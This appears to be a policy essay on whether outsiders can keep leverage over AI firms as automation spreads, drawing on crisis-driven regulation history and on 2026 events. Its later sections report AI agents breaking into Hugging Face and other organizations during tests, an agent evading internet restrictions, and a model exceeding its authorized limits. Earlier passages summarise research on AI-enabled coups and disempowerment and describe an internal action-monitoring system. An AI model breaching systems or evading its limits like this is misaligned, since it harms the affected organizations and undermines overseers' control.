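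Some firms have reversed decisions to automate. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality, and the company started hiring people again. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice system. An outsider, the Finance Sector Union, got the cuts reversed by challenging them at Australia's workplace tribunal, and in August the bank admitted that it still needed the jobs and apologized.

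These reversals count against a strong version of premise 4. But they were easy, because little time had passed and many people can do customer service work. An insurer that wanted to restore human judgement after ten years of automation, in work that takes ten years to learn, would have far fewer people to hire.

Staff at the frontier AI firms do some of the most specialized work, and automation is changing it quickly. One employee quoted by Anthropic had not personally written any code for about five months. Another said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Anthropic chose these remarks from internal discussions, so they don't show how common the experience is. At OpenAI, attendance at several teams' help sessions for researchers fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. The researchers may simply be getting faster help from AI, but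 the sessions also let colleagues learn how one another's systems work, which would be hard to recover from written records.

### Employees as a source of leverage

Automation may also remove people through whom outsiders influence a firm. Employees can refuse to do something they think is wrong, leak documents about it, or resign and publicly explain why. Regulators and journalists often depend on employees to find out what is happening, and a firm that needs its staff has to take their objections seriously.

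Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) apply this argument to an extreme case in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Anyone who wanted to seize power illegally has so far needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, and could be stopped if enough of them refused. AI systems that could do those jobs and were loyal to one leader would remove this obstacle. The danger is greater if the loyalty is secret, or if a few people, possibly including the head of an AI company, control the most capable systems.

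In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that states and companies have served people's interests partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI takes over these roles, institutions can drift away from human interests without anyone plotting it or breaking the law, even while citizens keep the right to vote. The process reinforces itself, because companies that grow rich through automation can use their wealth to influence the rules on automation.

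Both papers describe possible futures, and their arguments depend on how people design and distribute the AI systems. An AI workforce could be a better check than a human one if its developers trained it to refuse illegal orders, as Davidson and colleagues recommend. Human employees may obey such orders because they need the income, a pressure that a well-designed system doesn't face. The D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic makes this check harder to rely on in defence work because the court treated such training as manipulation.

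Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), which predates both papers, offers a broader reply. It considers the assumption that people whose AI systems faithfully serve them can copy whatever strategies other AI systems use to gain influence. If it holds, people don't lose influence merely because AI does the work. A union with good AI tools might monitor an automated firm better than it could through a few unhappy employees. But Christiano lists many ways the assumption could fail, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI systems that serve their individual users would not be enough to stop the drift they describe. Getting the tools would also be an obstacle, because the union would probably have to buy them from the same few firms it wanted to monitor.

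Automation weakens employees' power to refuse sooner than their power to disclose. Refusal stops working as soon as AI can do enough of a dangerous project to continue without the people who object, which may happen while hundreds of them still work there and could go public. Suppose each employee who understands the project has a 1 per cent chance of going public in a given year, independently of the others. With 1,000 such employees, someone almost certainly will. With 100 the chance is 63 per cent, and with 10 it is about 10 per cent. The chance could be lower in real firms if leaders keep the most loyal staff, or if the remaining staff no longer understand what the AI systems are doing.

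Automated work leaves a more complete record than human work. Mint reports that in August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and that a monitoring system checked every action before it took effect. The system examined more than one billion decisions that month and blocked over 20,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people looked at about 50 of the most serious cases. An inspector with access to these records could learn things that no employee would remember. But unless she has a legal right to see them, she needs the company's permission, whereas an employee can talk to her without it.

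### From the Maven protest to the Coxon resignation

The best-known success for employees refusing work came in 2018 at Google, which was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage under Project Maven, the programme behind the Maven Smart System that later used Claude. The New York Times reported in April that more than 3,000 employees had signed a letter asking Google to stay out of "the business of war", and Gizmodo reported in May that about a dozen had resigned. In June, Google said it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

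The protest changed what Google did, but the Pentagon continued the programme with other contractors. The change at Google didn't last. The company removed its pledge on weapons in February 2025, and by May 2026 it was among the companies with agreements covering classified military systems.

Employees tried again in 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their employers to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Both companies made agreements with the Pentagon anyway. Fewer people had signed than in 2018, and the government had just shown that it was willing to punish a company that refused. These facts explain the outcome at least as well as the possibility that automation had made the staff less powerful.

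The letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published in July 2026, had more support and a different aim. Its signers wanted the US government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". One version lists 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, and the number later passed 1,200. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that the signers came from nearly a dozen firms and included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

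Many executives signed the letter, so it is weak evidence of whether staff can overrule their leaders. The signers did not ask any company to stop anything, and nobody threatened to stop work. Signers also disagreed about what they wanted. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to panic in a crisis. The letter did give outsiders useful evidence that many of the people automating AI research were worried about losing control of it.

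Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September is a clearer test of disclosure. Coxon had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. Before he left, he raised his concerns with his bosses and considered moving to a safety role, according to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* He then wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

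Coxon leaked no documents, and AI researchers had given similar warnings before. Part of his credibility came from giving up his equity, which Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. Support from colleagues still at Anthropic probably helped too. One of them was Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment science (how to make AI systems do what people intend). Hubinger said Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

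The political reaction was broader than the response to earlier warnings from AI company staff and drew in lawmakers who seldom take part in debates about AI, according to a Reuters report in BNN Bloomberg's *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026). Solender counted dozens of members of Congress calling for urgent action, and The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the letter with uniting three senators behind one bill. But congressional leaders showed little urgency, and one senior Democrat said privately that Coxon was wrong. His effect is also hard to separate from that of the summer's AI hacking incidents, which had already alarmed many of the same people.

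Anthropic lost only one researcher through the resignation, which can't have slowed its work much. Coxon seems to have understood this. He urged other researchers to consider whether to stay quiet or push for different conditions, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*. If hundreds of them had refused to train the next model in 2026, they could probably have delayed it, since by the firms' accounts people still set the direction of research and often had to correct the agents. The same threat will be less effective if AI systems learn to do that work too.

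Governments can make disclosure more likely even as the number of insiders falls. Coxon testified before the New York City Council on 5 October, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. The council was considering a proposal to give whistleblowers part of any fines their reports bring in. Suppose only ten people understand a dangerous project, and the reward raises each one's chance of speaking out from 1 to 5 per cent a year. The chance that at least one speaks out that year then rises from about 10 to 40 per cent. A reward can't restore employees' power to refuse, because that depends on the firm still needing them.

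## Whether crises give outsiders new leverage

Automation may weaken employees as a check on a firm, but a disaster can suddenly give outsiders new power over it. Premise 5 is that nothing restores outsiders' leverage once they have lost it. The objection is that visible harm has repeatedly let legislators impose rules that a rich industry had blocked for years. The best-known examples come from US drug, shipping and banking law, which also provides evidence that the effect can fade or help the wrong people.

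### How a crisis opens a policy window

The political scientist John Kingdon developed the idea of a policy window in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), after interviewing people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He described three processes that run mostly separately. Officials come to see a condition as a problem. Specialists draft and refine proposals, often for years before anyone wants them. Elections and changes in the national mood alter what politicians will support. A law becomes likely when a recognized problem, a workable proposal and a favourable political mood coincide. This window soon closes, because attention moves on or officials feel they have dealt with the problem.

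Thomas Birkland studied the events that open many of these windows. In *After Disaster* (1997) he defined a focusing event as sudden, fairly rare and harmful, concentrated in one place or community, and known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. Firms and regulators usually learn about a problem first, which gives them the power to decide how to present it, but they lose that head start when an oil spill makes the evening news.

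A crisis changes a legislator's calculation in several ways. It raises an issue's salience, which in Culpepper's theory removes much of business's advantage. It also discredits assurances. In October 2008, Alan Greenspan, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, admitted to Congress that he had been wrong to trust banks' self-interest to protect their shareholders. A crisis makes inaction risky too. *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?* (Romano, 2024) argues that legislators who want re-election will conclude in a financial crisis that they must pass something, even though they can't yet know which policy is best. *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (Coffee, 2012) adds that a crisis encourages ambitious politicians to do the demanding work of organizing scattered people, such as investors, who otherwise lose to small, well-funded groups.

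In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, Carpenter and Sin (2007) write that scholars commonly believe new regulatory laws follow crises, tragedies or scandals, but that the idea remains "virtually unexamined in empirical and historical analyses". A law that follows a disaster might have passed anyway, so to show that the disaster created leverage, we need to know what legislators could have passed without it.

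### Bills that were already waiting

In 1933 Senator Royal Copeland introduced a bill to replace the 1906 US food and drug law, which let companies sell new medicines without testing whether they were poisonous. By 1937 the two sides had settled most of their arguments over the bill, but Congress had stalled, according to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981). That autumn a Tennessee company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in a chemical relative of antifreeze. It killed 105 patients, according to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* (1995). The Food and Drug Administration could act against the product only because its name, "Elixir Sulfanilamide", wrongly implied that it contained alcohol, which counted as mislabelling. President Roosevelt signed the new law on 25 June 1938.

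The deaths probably affected the law's content more than whether it passed. Cavers writes in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that there was seldom reason to doubt that some law would pass, and that its supporters spent five years trying to stop opponents from removing the essential parts. The outcry strengthened the drug provisions, so that companies had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. *Part II*, a chapter of the FDA's official history, says that public anger both reshaped these provisions and pushed the bill through Congress.

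The thalidomide crisis helped pass a proposal that happened to be available. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating high drug prices since 1959, and by the summer of 1962 his colleagues had removed much of his bill. On 15 July the Washington Post reported that an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept thalidomide off the US market by repeatedly asking its maker for better safety data. President Kennedy signed a strengthened bill 87 days later. It required companies to prove that their drugs worked, although thalidomide's problem was safety and Kelsey had already blocked it using the 1938 law. The crisis did not revive Kefauver's original plan to lower prices by weakening drug patents.

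The oil-spill bill had been pending the longest. Congress had debated a comprehensive law on liability for spills since the mid-1970s, but the two chambers disagreed about whether federal law should override stricter state laws. In 1986 Congress created a clean-up fund but didn't authorize anyone to spend from it. On 24 March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Two more tanker accidents followed in 1990, off California and Texas, while Congress was still working on the bill. Both chambers approved the Oil Pollution Act without opposition in their final votes, and President Bush signed it that August. The Act authorized spending from the fund, raised shipowners' liability and left states free to set stricter rules. It also required tankers in US waters to have double hulls, though owners of some single-hulled ships had until 2015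 to comply.

### Derivatives from 1998 to 2010

The drug and shipping cases are weak tests of premise 5 because Congress could have acted at any time if it had found the votes. The history of derivatives is a harder test. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a borrower defaults. In May 1998 Brooksley Born, who chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a paper asking whether privately negotiated derivatives needed more disclosure and oversight. The Treasury secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) publicly objected the same day. They feared that merely asking the questions would cast doubt on whether existing contracts were legal.

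That September, Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with an enormous derivatives portfolio, nearly collapsed. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York arranged for 14 financial firms to put about $3.6 billion into the fund. The crisis was sudden, harmful and widely reported, yet in October Congress barred the CFTC from issuing new derivatives rules for six months. Financial firms and wealthy investors had borne the losses, so voters had little reason to be angry. Senior officials still vouched for the market, and Born had published only questions, so Congress had no proposed rule to adopt. In December 2000 Congress attached to a spending bill the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which barred the CFTC and the SEC from regulating most of these contracts.

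So far the case fits the argument that leverage falls as an industry grows, though Born lost largely because other government officials disagreed with her. The industry also lobbied against her, but it didn't have to overpower the government, because the most senior financial officials already shared its view.

The face value of privately negotiated derivatives then grew about sevenfold, from $95 trillion when the 2000 law passed to $673 trillion in June 2008, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash. Face value greatly overstates the money at risk, and the contracts' gross market value in 2008 was about $20 trillion. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve lent $85 billion to the insurer AIG, which could not meet its obligations, many of them on derivatives that insured other firms against default.

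In July 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act. It repealed most of the exemptions in the 2000 law and required derivatives dealers to register, report their trades, and send standardized contracts through clearing houses, which stand between buyer and seller so that one firm's default is less likely to bring down another.

This refutes premise 5 in its absolute form. By 2010 a statute had taken away the regulators' authority, the market was several times larger than in 1998, and the government had just shown how much it depended on the banks. Outsiders still won more control than Born had proposed, but only 12 years after she raised the question and after a crisis in which the United States lost almost nine million jobs. In the earlier worked example, the prospect of a disaster justified waiting only if the disaster was small, so by that standard waiting for the 2008 crisis was a very bad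 decision.

### Whether the gains last

In *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, Coffee (2018) argues that financial reforms follow a "Regulatory Sine Curve". An angry public makes strong legislation possible. Attention then fades, and organized industry groups regain their usual advantage. Regulators write weak rules or enforce them half-heartedly, or the legislature cuts the rules back. Coffee traces the pattern to the South Sea Bubble of 1720.

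Bankers' pay is his clearest example. Citigroup lost $27.7 billion in 2008 and still created a bonus pool of $5.33 billion. Section 956 of the Dodd-Frank Act required regulators to curb pay that encouraged reckless risks. In 2011 they proposed rules that would have let each large bank's board decide which of its traders could cause serious losses and so needed restrictions. Even that version never took effect. In 2016 regulators drafted rules that were tougher in some respects, but the Trump administration shelved the project.

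Congress also raised the size at which a bank automatically faced the strictest supervision, from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Coffee thinks the old threshold was probably too low, but he notes that Countrywide, the mortgage lender at the centre of the 2008 crisis, would have fallen between the two. Five years after he wrote, Silicon Valley Bank failed with about $209 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve said in its own review that the looser approach after 2018 had hindered its supervisors.

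Derivatives rules weakened too. Coffee reports that US banks moved some trades to foreign subsidiaries, outside the CFTC's reach. In December 2014 Congress largely repealed a provision that would have pushed some derivatives out of federally insured banks, again through a year-end spending bill. Part of the industry's advantage after a law passes is intellectual. *After Dodd-Frank* argues that financial firms supply many of the concepts and analytical tools that regulators use to write the rules, which gives the firms political power when nobody contests those tools.

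Coffee accepts that reforms can partly survive, and he calls the remaining limits on banks' risk-taking clearly better than what existed before 2010. The rules that Congress adopted after the 1929 crash survived largely untouched for about half a century. European legislators acted more slowly after 2008 but reversed much less, perhaps because no single party or election controls the European Union's institutions.

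Romano thinks the sine curve is wrong. She counted words that impose obligations, such as "shall" and "must", in US banking regulations from 1915 to 2015. The total rose almost continuously. The largest dip came in the late 1990s, and the count passed its earlier peak within three years of the low point. She also compared 25 important banking laws, ten of which Congress passed during a financial crisis or within two years of one. The crisis laws contained 1,220 such words on average, compared with 339 for the others. In the year or two after a crisis law, regulation grew between 2.5 and 6.7 times as fast as after an ordinary one.

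Both accounts can be right, because a word count is a poor measure of what firms have to do. Regulators never adopted the pay rule, but that did not lower Romano's total. Raising a threshold can free two dozen banks from a rule without removing a single "must" from its text. Her data also stop in 2015, before the main changes that worry Coffee. But Coffee chose five areas where he thought deregulation had gone too far, and a list of surviving reforms would look more encouraging. Romano's figures make it hard to believe that the industry gets everything back. Coffee's cases are better evidence about leverage, because they concern what particular firms were still free to do.

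### Laws that Congress writes in a hurry

Romano objects to the quality of the laws that crises produce. In *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, she argues that Congress legislates when it knows least about what went wrong, so it adopts ready-made solutions that often fit badly and are then hard to revise. Even Coffee's account offers some support for this. He concedes that the trading banned by the Volcker Rule, one of the Dodd-Frank Act's best-known provisions, did not cause the 2008 crash, though he still thinks the ban makes sense.

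Her objection is a problem for anyone who relies on policy windows. Having a proposal ready makes a law possible, but that proposal predates the disaster and may have been written for a different problem. Complicated rules can also protect the largest firms. Romano quotes Lloyd Blankfein, then chief executive of Goldman Sachs, who said that burdensome regulation acted as "a bit of a moat around our business".

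Romano proposes giving crisis laws an expiry date and requiring a review before then, as The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate During a Financial Crisis* (2018) explains. But if Coffee is right about fading attention, an expiry date gives the industry a scheduled chance to let a law lapse when few voters are paying attention. A compulsory review without an expiry date would reduce that risk. Coffee also thinks the flaws Romano worries about rarely last. When an audit requirement of 2002 proved too expensive for small companies, regulators and Congress soon relaxed it.

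### When the firm or the state gains

A crisis can give firms more bargaining power while it lasts. In *The power of inaction*, the political scientist Cornelia Woll compares how governments rescued their banks after 2008 in pairs of countries where she might have expected similar results. She describes a game of chicken in which the government and the banks both want to prevent a collapse, and whoever can wait longer pays less. If the banks won't organize or finance a rescue together, the state has to do it for them. Ireland's government guaranteed its banks' debts, at ruinous cost to taxpayers, while Danish banks agreed to contribute to a shared scheme.

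Woll (2016) argues in *Politics in the Interest of Capital* that structural power, not lobbying, explains these differences. An industry has structural power when the economy needs it, so its firms can benefit without asking for anything.

Governments also had leverage, though. In October 2008 the US Treasury pressed nine large banks to accept public capital, including some that said they didn't need it. Banks had the most leverage that autumn, when the payment system could have collapsed within days if governments had refused to help. Legislators' leverage peaked some months later, once the system was stable but the public was still furious. Congress finished the Dodd-Frank Act 22 months after the worst week of the crisis. A government that can't keep essential services running during an emergency may give up terms in the first days that it could have demanded later.

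An AI crisis could follow either pattern. The company that made Elixir Sulfanilamide had no power of this kind, because patients could do without its product. A crash in AI investment would look more like the 2008 financial crisis, with firms asking for help and the government afraid to refuse. If the software that handles claims for half of all insurers turned out to cheat customers, the case would resemble both, because its maker would be unpopular but hard to do without.

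The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that the US government expanded its powers in each great emergency of the twentieth century, above all the two world wars and the Depression, and afterwards gave back only part of them. This pattern may benefit officials rather than the public. Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the government later relied on it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk until 2015.

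Higgs's argument matters here because outsiders have different interests, as the Pentagon showed when it used its powers against Anthropic. Even so, new official power sometimes protects people. Reason Foundation's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a libertarian review of a book by Carpenter, describes how FDA officials exploited opportunities to expand their influence. One of those expansions gave Kelsey the power to keep thalidomide off the market. Crises also aren't the only cause of state growth. Romano found that banking regulation grew by about 10 per cent a year between 1961 and 1976, almost as fast as after the 2008 crisis, although Congress passed only one important banking law in those years.

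### Crises that changed little

Famous successes are a biased sample, because people remember the disasters that led to laws. *Policy Shock* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) compares responses to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes in the United States, Europe and Japan. The responses ranged from tighter standards to cosmetic changes that hid inaction. The concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, lists US mass shootings and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy as crises that perhaps produced no significant regulatory change. It also lists a major reform that happened without a crisis, the 1990 programme to reduce acid rain.

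The book can't be used to estimate how often crises lead to strong rules, because its editors chose cases in which some change had followed. Romano's banking study is less selective, and all three financial crises it covers led to legislation. But three crises in one industry are a small sample, and the savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s affected regulation much less than the other two. Ohlrogge (2022), in *Financial Crises and Legislation*, measured laws' importance differently and found that the link with crises was strong for securities laws and far weaker for banking laws. Outsiders evidently pass some important rules in years without a crisis too.

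Comparisons within one industry are more useful. The Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010 killed 11 workers and released more than ten times as much oil as the *Exxon Valdez*. The government reorganized the agency responsible for offshore drilling and tightened its rules, but Congress passed no comprehensive safety law. Balleisen (2014), in *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, asked whether the changes were limited or cosmetic. The size of the harm doesn't determine the result. Balleisen's list of influences also includes how much work the government had already done on reforms that others had blocked, whether there were obvious villains and victims, and whether people thought the same thing could happen to them.

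The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan gave many governments the same evidence at the same time. Germany, which got less than a quarter of its electricity from nuclear power, shut its oldest reactors within days and passed a law to close the rest by 2022. It had already passed a phase-out law in 2002, which a later government softened. France, which got about three-quarters of its electricity from nuclear power, kept its reactors running. The two countries' politics differ in many other ways, but the contrast is what we would expect if dependence limits how a government can respond to a crisis.

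### Conditions for lasting leverage

Four conditions seem to help outsiders turn a crisis into lasting rules: a visible cause, a ready proposal, an agency that can apply the rules, and an industry that the government can restrain without causing an immediate collapse.

| Crisis | Visible cause | Ready proposal | Agency in place | Restraint without collapse | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | One product | Bill from 1933 | FDA | Yes | Safety review before sale, still required |
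| *Exxon Valdez*, 1989 | One ship | Bills from the 1970s | Coast Guard | Yes, with a long phase-in | Double hulls on tankers |
| Long-Term Capital Management, 1998 | One fund | Questions only | CFTC, opposed by other agencies | Disputed | Weaker regulation |
| Financial crisis, 2008 | Many causes | Partial | Several, with gaps in their authority | Only after the rescue | Strong law, partly undone |
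| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | One well | No bill close to passing | Yes, but discredited | Yes | New rules, no comprehensive law |

This pattern comes from a few well-known cases, and it is easy to find conditions that fit when you already know how each case ended. After the 2008 crisis, outsiders won a strong law even though most of the conditions held only in part. The conditions are more useful for judging how durable a law will be than for predicting whether one will pass.

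Durability also depends on what happens if officials do nothing. Under the 1938 law as it now works, a company can't sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, so delay keeps the drug off the market. Under Section 956, banks could keep paying their traders as before until six agencies agreed on a rule, so delay favoured the banks. A law that makes firms seek permission therefore needs less continuing public attention than one that tells an agency to write restrictions later. But it does more damage if the restriction is mistaken, because it keeps a useful product off the market.

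### Whether gradual change would produce a focusing event

AI-driven organizational change is too gradual, and its victims too scattered, to fit Birkland's definition. The firm making the change also knows about it long before anyone else. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026) argues that AI governance is more likely to fail slowly, because institutions don't notice a change, than through a dramatic event. The AI incidents of 2026 were sudden enough, but they involved agents breaking into computer systems, not the reorganization of offices. Anger about a break-in may produce security rules that leave an automated claims department unchanged.

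A slow harm can still become a crisis if someone connects the cases. Carpenter and Sin describe thalidomide as a slowly materializing epidemic, unlike an instantaneous disaster such as the Bhopal gas leak. The drug went on sale in West Germany in 1957, and its maker withdrew it there only in November 1961, after doctors had linked it to birth defects. The doctors could make that link because the injuries were rare, severe and similar, and the mothers had taken the same drug. To find a pattern in slightly low insurance settlements, an investigator would need records from thousands of claims and a good estimate of what a human adjuster would have paid.

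The British Post Office scandal is a closer parallel, although it involved accounting software, not AI. From 1999 the Post Office used Horizon, a system that reported branch shortfalls that often didn't exist. The Post Office trusted the software over the people who ran the branches, and courts convicted more than 900 of them in cases that relied on Horizon's data. Computer Weekly published the stories of several victims in 2009, and a High Court judge ruled in 2019 that the software had serious faults. Most of the convictions still stood in January 2024, when a television drama about the victims drew millions of viewers. Less than five months later, Parliament passed a law to quash the convictions.

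In that case, good evidence existed for more than four years before the public attention that made legislation possible. A drama drew that attention, without any new disaster, by showing scattered people as individuals with a common story. The 2024 law provided a remedy for one group of victims but left in place the general presumption in English criminal courts that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't.

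## What followed the AI incidents of 2026

The AI incidents of 2026 reached Congress within days, whereas Parliament acted on the Post Office scandal about fifteen years after Computer Weekly published the first victims' stories. In July, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that agents it had been running in an internal test were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR later found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the test took part.

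On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organizations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The earliest case dated from April. Reuters reported a fourth case in September.

These sudden, harmful incidents were focusing events in Birkland's sense. The Hugging Face case met his timing condition unusually well because the victim published the news before OpenAI knew it was responsible. OpenAI therefore had no head start in deciding how to present it. Anthropic announced its own cases, and the public learned of the earliest one about three months late.

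### Pauses that the firms could end themselves

The firms reacted first. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 31 August Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

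OpenAI went further in September. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that the company said it would pause nearly all other tool-using training and testing of its most capable models, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access on 20 September. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters's summary of the report, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

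Delaying a flagship product costs a company money, so the pauses were more than gestures. But they count as outsiders' leverage only if outside pressure caused them, and OpenAI had good reasons of its own to stop. An agent that ignores its limits endangers the company running it, and few customers would want to buy it. Fear of regulators may have made the pauses longer or broader, but nobody can separate that from ordinary caution. No outsider could have extended either company's pause. OpenAI decided when its August pause would end, and it began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

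### A voluntary accord and an investigation that came earlier

On 29 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord on AI with President Trump, who has encouraged the industry to police itself. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary, provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety, and leaves open the possibility of later regulation. A company that dropped its auditors would break a public promise to the president but face no penalty under the accord.

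The next day an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. An FTC investigation can force companies to hand over documents and can end in a binding order, so it was potentially much stronger than the accord. But Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in, so the break-in can't explain why it began, though it may have given the investigators more to ask about.

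The same agency was also trying to limit other regulators. On 1 July it voted 2–0 to seek comments on a statement that federal rules override state AI laws where the two conflict, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The statement named Colorado's AI Act as an example.

### State laws before and after July

Colorado is the best evidence that outsiders were losing ground before the incidents. The state had passed a broad AI law in 2024, and xAI and the US Justice Department both sued. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a weaker replacement that gave them most of what they could have hoped for. Broadband Breakfast reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

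Congress was considering a similar measure for the whole country. On 4 June two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have placed a three-year ban, which Congress could renew, on state regulation of how companies build AI models, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). National rules would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, removing rules that outsiders had already won.

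Two California bills on outside checks also predate the incidents. As introduced in early 2025, SB 813 would have let the state approve private organizations to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models some protection against injury lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and let the public report their misconduct. Both were the kind of ready proposal that Kingdon thought a policy window needs. But a law built on these earlier ideas would be weak evidence of how much leverage the break-ins created.

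### Congress before the election

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, House members introduced two national bills on frontier safety, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. The FRONTIER Act, which came out of the June draft, would make the largest developers publish risk plans, report serious incidents and accept independent audits (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Its drafters had settled most of these requirements before they knew about the break-in.

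Neither bill moved quickly. By mid-September, 11 bills from the June package had cleared the House Science Committee, but none had reached the House floor. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" and hoped for a vote in December, Saxena reports. In the Senate, Republican John Kennedy planned to seek unanimous consent for a bill requiring AI companies to keep a "kill switch" under their own control. He thought anything larger "would be impossible" before the election and probably in the weeks after it (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress' AI safety window is closing*). Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic that month drew public attention but didn't change the timetable, and Congress had not passed an AI safety law by the election.

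### Who gained power in November

On 3 November Democrats won both chambers of Congress, which Republicans had controlled for two years. They won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats also took six governorships from Republicans, for a total of 30, and gained full control of six more state governments.

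Democrats now need only four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes needed to pass an AI law. They will also choose the committee chairs, who decide which bills get a hearing and can summon executives to testify. Outsiders who want AI regulation therefore gained a lot of formal power in one night, in a year when the firms' revenue grew at record speed.

Voters also acted on AI directly. Opponents of development won 40 of 41 local contests about data centres (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). These results matter more than any accord, because developers can't ignore a local ban and plainly didn't want one. But bans control where firms build, and a company refused in one county can try the next. Even if enough counties refused data centres to slow the industry, the bans would not change what its systems are allowed to do.

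### How much the election was about AI

Estimates of how much AI mattered to voters depend heavily on how pollsters asked. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters said AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most crucial issue. Lau and colleagues cite a similar result from NBC. All three results may come from the same poll, since American television networks have long shared their exit polling.

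By contrast, when the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan asked respondents what drove their vote, 1 per cent chose AI, fewer than chose any other option, Mills reports. *Nine things on US voters' minds in midterm elections* (2026) describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 42 per cent of registered voters called limiting data-centre construction very important or the most important issue, but 48 per cent named the cost of living as the top issue in deciding their vote.

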